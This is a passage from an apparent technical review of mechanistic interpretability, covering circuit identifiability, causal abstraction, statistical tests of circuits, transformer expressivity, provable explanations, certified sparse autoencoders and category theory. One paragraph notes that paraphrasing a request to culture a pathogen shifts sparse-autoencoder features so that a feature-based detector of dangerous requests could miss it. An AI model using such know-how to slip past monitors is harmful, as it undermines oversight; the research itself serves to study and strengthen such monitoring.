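If we count n₁ as on above 0.5 and n₂ as on above 1, then n₁ computes OR, n₂ computes AND, and the output is on when n₁ is on and n₂ is off. If we instead choose thresholds of 1.5 and 0.25, then n₁ computes AND, n₂ computes OR, and the output is on when n₂ is on and n₁ is off. Both readings match every step for every input.

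An interchange intervention can decide between these two readings. We take the value of n₁ from the run with both inputs equal to 1 and put it into a run with only one input equal to 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, so it stays on. The first reading predicts this, because OR is true in both runs, while the second predicts that the output will switch off.

Méloux and colleagues found that interventions on trained networks still left many competing explanations. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The team then took just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each one passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

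As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four functions.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may do the same calculation twice. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise they added, so each explanation has few chances to fail. They also examined a harder case, a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, though those layers had only three neurons each. They accept that large language models may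 not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why it disappears.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also proposes choosing the shortest explanation that is faithful enough, but this would not decide between two explanations of about the same length. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and researchers have to justify leaving any component out. They also consider accepting more than one explanation if the goal is only to predict or control the network.

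### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, so it assumes that the network represents each variable linearly. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some features seem to be nonlinear. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from activations to variables is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm a network uses.

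The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in every layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activation determines which input produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation, even if the network never computes it. After a swap, the map only has to convert the result back into an activation that makes the network output the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

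The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one task, the network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for the most natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer there. When the maps were nonlinear, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy.

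They then used Pythia language models on a task called *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps still aligned them with the algorithm. The maps even aligned untrained models of every size perfectly.

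The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the task during training, while the largest nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify why it should favour linear representations. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

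Linear maps can leave ambiguity too. Suppose a network that adds three numbers has neurons u = x + y + z and v = x + y − z, and outputs u. If we look at the individual neurons, the network seems to add all three numbers in one step and ignore v. But after a rotation and rescaling, the coordinates are (u + v)/2 = x + y and (u − v)/2 = z, which match a two-step algorithm that adds x and y, then adds z. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the first coordinate with its value from (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs.

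Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such interventions may activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

A second reply is to test the map on new kinds of input, since a map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers is likely to fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A third reply is to report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, but researchers who use probes have argued over this trade-off for years without agreeing on how much complexity to allow.

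### Is a circuit better than chance?

A circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components, might reproduce the model's behaviour without being special. A *hypothesis test* can help check this by calculating the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming a *null hypothesis* is true. If this probability, the p-value, is below a chosen threshold, often 5%, one rejects the null hypothesis.

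Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into such tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- *Independence*: after one removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
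- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit matters.

To test whether a circuit is minimal, Shi and colleagues estimate how much effect removing an unnecessary connection has. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections and measure the change, repeating this many times. They count a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect than removing these random ones.

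Researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were already known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

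The last two circuits are from GPT-2-small, and the two above them are from toy transformers. In the year task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for this task, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

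In the first two columns, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. Almost any circuit would pass a test with too few examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw.

A less strict test compares the circuit with random ones. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. Rejecting this hypothesis at the 5% level requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random ones. The circuits for IOI and for years beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, and the two smaller circuits beat random circuits that contained 30%. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though most fail the ideal tests.

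How researchers remove a circuit also matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt whose important words had been changed, removing the IOI or year circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero, so damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### New samples and random networks

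The evidence for a circuit also depends on the prompts. Shi and colleagues warn that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar recurring problem in the field, in which ablating a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proves brittle on prompts from a different distribution.

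Resampling can measure some of this instability. In a *bootstrap*, researchers draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and search for the circuit again. If a connection appears in 95 of 100 searches, it hardly depends on which prompts were in the sample. If it appears in 50, the published diagram could easily have left it out. But a bootstrap can't show what would happen with different kinds of prompt, and a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

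A network with random weights is another null model. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing, so whatever a method finds in it cannot be a learned algorithm. Sutter and colleagues present their own results and also cite earlier work in which causal abstraction methods sometimes scored above chance on random models. Joshi and colleagues report a similar problem, which Heap and colleagues found in 2025. Automated labels of sparse features can score highly even on random structure.

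A high score in a random network can be correct, since Hänni and colleagues proved that wide random layers represent combinations of features. But that score reflects the architecture, the inputs or the method, so only the difference between the trained and random networks' scores is evidence about what training added.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes arise because researchers don't say exactly which quantity they are trying to measure. They sort claims using the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Their main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

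| Rung | Question | A positive result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | that this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | that this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this one prompt? | that the change works on other prompts |

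Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder can't support a claim on a higher one. For example, an automated label for a sparse feature may predict when the feature is active, but researchers often treat this association as the feature's meaning. Ablating a circuit shows its effect on the tested prompts, but doesn't rule out that another circuit would have had the same effect.

The next step is to say which explanations the evidence cannot separate. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such explanations an *equivalence class*. One of their examples is a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. A theorem guarantees that, under its assumptions, the autoencoder recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoder can't separate them. Identifying a dictionary from activations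 alone has similar limits, but here a researcher could collect texts in which only one of the two changes.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified change to a specified prompt. A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments at the same moment, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation in the second run. Geiger and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, noting that neural networks are completely closed and controlled systems. It is harder to know whether the changed activation stands for the concept in the claim, or what would happen in cases nobody has run.

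### Comparing two networks without explaining either

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to check whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require stating the algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

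To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the activations of one variant are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. They make this comparison n times from each network's side, count the total number s of cases in which the variant of the same network was closer, and compute

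congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks can't be told apart, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s = 2n and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

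They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But the comparison covered only two families, so any other difference between them, such as architecture or training data, could also explain the pattern. A better test would use models from the same family that solve a task in different ways.

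The method still requires some interpretation, because someone has to find each model's circuit before they can safely alter the rest. If that circuit is wrong, the variants may not share the original's algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove conditions under which similar activations are necessary and sufficient for two networks to share an interpretation, but high congruity doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

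### Checks that cost little

Some of these checks need almost no extra computation. Researchers can test an alignment map on names, numbers or sentence patterns absent from its training data. They can test rival algorithms on the same recorded activations, including the trivial algorithm with no intermediate steps. They can also state which quantity they measured, over which prompts and with which kind of ablation, and check the main result with a second kind.

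Comparing a circuit with 100 random ones requires many runs of the model but no training. Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy roughly doubles the computation, which is practical for most studies of small models, and would have revealed the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained. Bootstrapping a circuit is practical if the search uses edge attribution patching. Searching through every possible explanation, as Méloux and colleagues did, is feasible only for tiny networks, and even there they had to leave out the larger circuits.

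## What can the theory of computation rule out, and can an explanation be proved?

Statistical tests check explanations of one network at a time. Researchers in the theory of computation instead study every network of a given kind. They can show that no transformer can implement certain algorithms, and that no fast method finds the right circuit in every network. Other researchers have tried to turn explanations of particular networks into mathematical proofs.

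### Transformers as circuits of gates

A *formal language* is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with more 1s than 0s. A transformer recognises a language if it answers "yes" for exactly the strings in the set. Traditional theory ranks languages by the kind of grammar or step-by-step machine they require. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) consider Boolean circuits a better comparison, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

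A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that each compute a simple function of bits. (In interpretability, a circuit is instead part of a trained model.) The *depth* of a Boolean circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates may include thresholds, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Each input length has its own circuit, so researchers usually also require *uniformity*: a simple algorithm must be able to write down the circuit for any length.

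For example, suppose we want to know whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. One layer of threshold gates checks whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. The next layer combines neighbouring gates to find the exact number, since "at least three but not at least four" means three. A final gate checks whether that number is odd. The circuit's depth does not depend on n.

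Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. They assumed that its numbers have O(log n) bits of precision for an input of n tokens, and that its feedforward parts need little memory. The bound holds because threshold circuits of constant depth can do all the arithmetic in a layer, including adding n numbers at once, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

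The precision assumption matters less than it first appeared. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the bound to softmax attention with a number of bits that grows polynomially with n. With fixed precision, as in real hardware, the limit is stricter. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) implies that such a transformer can't recognise the language of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, even with bidirectional attention.

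### What the bound rules out

The toy networks in the section on algebra composed two permutations of five objects. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that composing a long list of permutations is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. Similarly, Chiang points out that transformers can check whether the brackets match in a Boolean formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), but can't compute the value of such formulas at every length unless TC⁰ equals a class that contains it, called NC¹. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

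These limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs. We can compose 32 permutations by combining neighbours in pairs, which leaves 16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so five rounds are enough. A list of 1,024 takes ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers may be able to carry out that many rounds, so the limits don't show that any particular model fails at a particular length.

A simpler argument rules out the explanation that a model carries a running result through a list in one pass, however long the list is. Each update needs the result of the previous one, and the model can make only a fixed number of such updates per layer. The pairing method avoids this problem by using fewer rounds. If the conjecture is true, the TC⁰ bound shows that no other shortcut works at every length with a fixed number of layers either.

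Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that threshold circuits would be a good language for describing the mechanisms researchers extract from transformers, but they leave the conversion to future work.

### More steps, more power

The bound doesn't apply when a model reads its own output. In *chain of thought*, a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. To compose a list of permutations, it can write the running product after each one, so each pass has to compose only two permutations.

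How much this helps depends on the number of intermediate tokens. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), transformers stay within L, the class of problems a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, when the number of tokens is proportional to log n. When it is proportional to n, they can recognise every regular language, meaning any language a finite-state machine can recognise. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result that, with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

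*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that allowing even slightly more chain-of-thought steps makes more problems solvable. If r(n) is a suitable number of steps, at least n, then r(n)^(1+ε) steps solve strictly more problems than r(n) steps for any positive ε. For example, n^1.01 steps solve some problems that n steps can't.

The proof starts from the fact that transformers with chain of thought and ordinary computers can simulate each other. This shows only that a much larger budget helps, because simulating a transformer is slow when every new token attends to all earlier ones. Le and colleagues add meaningless symbols to the input, so the same number of steps becomes a smaller budget relative to the input's length. If a slightly larger budget never helped, repeating this trick would show that a much larger one never helps, which contradicts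 the first result.

All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. They don't show that training would find them.

### Writing a transformer as a program

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, offers a way to construct suitable weights. A variable in RASP holds one value for each token, and each operation corresponds to part of a transformer. The `select` operation compares all pairs of positions to produce an attention pattern, `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, and `selector_width` counts those positions. Arithmetic on individual values corresponds to the MLP. This program sorts a list of different numbers:

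```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank    = selector_width(smaller)
place   = select(rank, indices, ==)
sorted  = aggregate(place, tokens)
```

Suppose the list is 30, 10, 20. The first line makes each number attend to all the smaller ones, and the second counts them, which gives the ranks 2, 0 and 1. The third line makes each position, numbered from 0, attend to the number whose rank equals that position. The last line copies those numbers, giving 10, 20, 30. The program needs at least two attention layers, because the second attention pattern depends on the ranks. Tokens must also be able to attend to later positions.

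Transformers have to count tokens indirectly, because attention weights always add up to one. One solution is to make every position also attend to a start marker. If a position attends equally to the marker and w other tokens, the marker receives a weight of 1/(w + 1), and an MLP can compute w from this weight.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns such programs into transformer weights. This gives interpretability researchers models whose algorithm they know in advance. Both compiled circuits passed all three of the ideal tests that Shi and colleagues used, which makes it harder to blame the tests when other circuits fail. Sun and Toneva could tell that their measure separated sorting from counting because they had written the programs themselves.

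However, compiled models are unusually tidy. The compiler normally gives each variable its own directions, so there is no superposition, and the weights contain no memorised training data. If a tool fails on a compiled model, there is little reason to trust it on a trained one, but success is much weaker evidence about how the tool will do on trained models.

### Finding circuits is hard in the worst case

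*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs. One task it considers is finding a *sufficient circuit*, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input when everything else is removed. Trying every subset of neurons quickly becomes impossible as networks grow, since even 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

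Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but a method that always found one in polynomial time would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere.

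The search remains hard in general even if the network has only a few layers, or if we accept a circuit that exceeds the smallest possible size by at most a fixed number of neurons. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, or a small set to patch.

Less ambitious searches can be fast. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron we know it needs, though it may not need all the others. To find one, we can list the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them from the start of the list. The full network gives the right output, and we can assume the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must make the output wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons.

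In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published a widely used automatic method that removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the model's behaviour. Since it runs in polynomial time, Adolfi and colleagues don't expect it to solve the hard problems, but they argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that some published circuits contain many unnecessary connections.

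Assuming the usual conjectures, worst-case hardness means that any fast method fails on some networks, but not necessarily on trained language models. NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice, and the versions that concern a single input can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier. They consider the evidence so far unfavourable because existing methods often produce inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, but poor methods could also explain those results.

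The proofs also require an exact match in output, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matches for future work. Researchers who accept a circuit that explains 80% of a behaviour are solving a different problem. The results do imply that using a fast method doesn't by itself guarantee finding the smallest circuit, so a claim that a circuit is the smallest needs separate evidence.

### An explanation that shortens a proof

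A result about all networks doesn't settle what can be proved about a particular network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) as an example of provable circuit discovery in vision models. Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that compose permutations. Their approach built on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that a good explanation should yield a short proof that the model performs well.

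They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They worked by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received, relative to the others, by about 3.4. So if the input contains one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 40s combined.

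Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a theorem that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A proof's length is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For these models, the proof only needs to check simpler sequences that keep an input's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences that match an input, it must be right on that input too. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst case for how these affect the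 output.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9 |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3 |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2 |
| The same without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9 |

The third column gives the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 percentage points.

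The last two rows show how understanding can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose the model's margin is f(y) + g(y, z), where y has two possible values. For the first, f is 10 and g is between −8.5 and −7.5. For the second, f is 0 and g is between 0.5 and 1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the model is always right. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 − 8.5 = −8.5, which is too low to prove this. But if we know that g depends mostly on y, we can first add the average of g for each y to f, which gives 2 and 1. Subtracting the largest remaining variation, 0.5, from the smaller of these gives the true minimum.

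Gross and colleagues also found that the same kind of proof gave better bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely. In one group of proofs, which replaced the matrix of attention scores with its largest component, the bound tended to be higher in models where this component was more dominant. A proof can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful as well as whether it is short. They could not find a way to verify the copying step with much less computation, and they cite this step as an example of a component they don't fully understand.

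### Why small errors blocked shorter proofs

The matrix of attention scores is very close to rank one, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the next. But computing the whole matrix takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of its factors instead. Each approximation had a small error. Because they didn't know how these errors combined, they had to assume the worst case, which gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error and too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

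Suppose 10,000 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01, add up in one output. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 100. If the signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it rules that case out, and there may be no short reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is a general problem in neural networks. Their models had one layer and no MLP, and larger models have many more places for such errors to build up.

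The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded this work, has proposed giving up strict proof in such cases. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), its researchers Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe *heuristic estimates*. These treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example, the estimate starts from

Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

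and sets every unknown covariance to zero. With 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the variance is 1, which gives the typical total of 1. An explanation of the network would then consist of the covariances that matter, and adding them would improve the estimate.

A later discovery can overturn a heuristic estimate, which can't happen to a correct proof. If every pair of errors in the example has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the total rises from 1 to about 101, and its typical size rises from 1 to about 10. Looking at a few pairs wouldn't reveal such a small correlation. An estimate is also less useful for rare failures, which may happen precisely when many errors push in the same direction. Gross and colleagues mention heuristic estimates as a possible solution but don't test them.

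### Do sparse features survive a synonym?

Ladner and Althoff apply proof to language models, but to a narrower claim. Researchers often interpret a model through a *replacement network* that imitates an MLP, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the interpretation stays the same when the wording changes slightly. In their opening example, paraphrasing a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changes its leading features to ones that describe workplace culture. Someone who relied on those features to detect dangerous requests would miss the paraphrased one.

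They first replaced one word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary, then did the same for all the content words before a chosen target, and finally had a language model rephrase the sentence. Each time, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. The table gives the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, averaged over layers. If two lists of 20 share ten features, this overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

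| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
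| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Results for a fifth model, Gemma 3 1B, were similar to those for Llama. The paper's largest loss of overlap, 95%, comes from the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, and most of the other replacement networks were much more stable. But the team tried only some paraphrases, and others could reduce the overlap further.

Unstable features don't necessarily mean that a replacement network is wrong, because a faithful sparse autoencoder should show different features when the model's own activations change. Ladner and Althoff make the same point about their results. They found that GPT-2 changes its most likely next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Some of these changes may be appropriate, because a dictionary synonym can suit a different sense of the word.

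### Certifying one layer at a time

To separate the two explanations, Ladner and Althoff measure how closely the replacement network matches the model. They construct a continuous set of activations around those that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. A sparse autoencoder passes their test for a tolerance δ if no coordinate of h − SAE(h) is larger than δ for any activation h in the set. For a transcoder, the test compares its output with the MLP's.

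Since the set contains infinitely many points, they use *reachability analysis*, which carries a whole set through a network and computes a region that must contain every possible output. Such regions can be too large. For example, if we know only that x is between 1 and 2, and treat the two terms of x − x as unrelated, we conclude that the difference is between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Modern verifiers track many such dependencies, but some of the excess remains and grows from layer to layer.

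The method gives an upper limit on the error, while searching for bad activations gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so a weak verifier doesn't fully explain the growing error. In layer 1, the team certified that the sparse autoencoder's error was typically below 1. This limit is not small in context, because the paraphrases themselves changed the residual stream by similar amounts.

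They then fine-tuned GPT-2's layer 6 sparse autoencoder to reduce the certified error directly. This lowered the upper limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9, so the closer match did not come from using more features. But the verifier could prove that only two or three of the original top 20 features stay in the top 20 for every activation in the set, though more may be stable. Because the retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely, Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability largely to GPT-2 itself.

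So far, the certificates apply to each layer separately. The team built the set of activations at each layer from examples recorded there, rather than from a proof about what earlier layers can produce. To certify a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the set they certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified set is still about five times too small. They suggest using larger sets, using more computation, or retraining the language model to make it easier to verify.

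Even a certificate for the whole model would guarantee only that the error is small, not that the features are labeled correctly or that the model computes with them. Ladner and Althoff also warn that a faithful replacement network may be incomplete, because it may lack a feature for the dangerous property an auditor wants to detect.

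## What does category theory add beyond notation?

Ladner and Althoff certified single layers of GPT-2, but they could not yet combine the certificates into one for the whole model. Explanations raise the same difficulty, because correct explanations of every part are of little use unless they combine into a correct explanation of the whole. Category theory studies how things combine, and several groups have proposed it as a foundation for explaining neural networks.

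### An attention head as boxes and wires

A *category* consists of objects and *morphisms* between them. For example, the objects might be the spaces ℝᵈ and the morphisms the functions between them. If f goes from A to B and g goes from B to C, there must be a composite g ∘ f from A to C. Composition must be associative, and every object needs an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged. These are the only requirements, so matrices, random processes and computer programs can all be morphisms.

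A *string diagram* draws objects as wires and morphisms as boxes. Here is one attention head, read from left to right:

```
X ─●──────────────────────────────── add ── X′
   ├─ Q ─┐                            │
   ├─ K ─┴─ attend ─┐                 │
   └─ V ────────────┴─ mix ── O ──────┘
```

The wire X carries the residual stream of every token, and the dot copies it. The `attend` box computes the scores and applies the softmax, `mix` takes the weighted sums of the value vectors, and `add` adds the result to the residual stream. Joining boxes end to end means composing them, and drawing them side by side means running them in parallel. A category that allows both is called *monoidal*.

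The same picture describes every such head in every transformer. Category theorists call the wiring the *syntax* and the functions in the boxes the *semantics*. A *functor* links the two. It is a map F from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). In this case it assigns a space to each wire and a function to each box, and the rule means that the functions in the boxes determine the function of the whole diagram. Training changes the functor and leaves the diagram alone. (The cellular sheaves in the section on topology are functors too, from the nodes and edges of a graph to vector spaces.)

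Different diagrams can represent the same function. For example, replacing Q, K and `attend` with a single box that depends only on QᵀK removes the arbitrary scaling of queries and keys without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues made that replacement in 2021 with ordinary matrix algebra. Category theorists would like a general account of when one diagram is better than another.

### A theory of architectures

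Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply category theory to the design of networks. They want one theory to cover both the constraints that a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. The best-known constraint is *equivariance*,

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

which means that transforming the input by g and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first. Take a linear layer on an image with two pixels, and let g swap the pixels. The layer's matrix must then have rows (a, b) and (b, a). It has two free parameters instead of four, and each weight appears twice.

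The paper shows that equivariance is a special case of a broader condition, in which the operation need not belong to a group. Adding an item to the front of a list is such an operation. The condition for a function f on lists becomes

f(empty list) = r₀ and f(item, rest) = r₁(item, f(rest)).

This is a recurrent network, which applies the same function r₁ at every step to combine one item with a summary of the others. Gavranović and colleagues handle trainable weights by attaching a space of parameters to each morphism, and they express weight sharing as a wire that copies a parameter to two places. They derive several kinds of recurrent and tree-shaped networks this way.

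Such derivations can guarantee properties of every network with a given architecture, but they can't show what a particular network has learned, because the equations hold both before and after training.

Attention fits the theory less well. Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tensor Species*, slides for a talk by one of the paper's contributors, that nobody seems to have a good "purely algebraic" theory of attention, although it needs only sums of products and a softmax. They also warn against copying structures from ordinary programming. A pair of values takes twice the memory of one value, but the tensor product, which is the corresponding way to combine two vectors with b entries each, has b² entries.

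### Do transformers need a richer logic?

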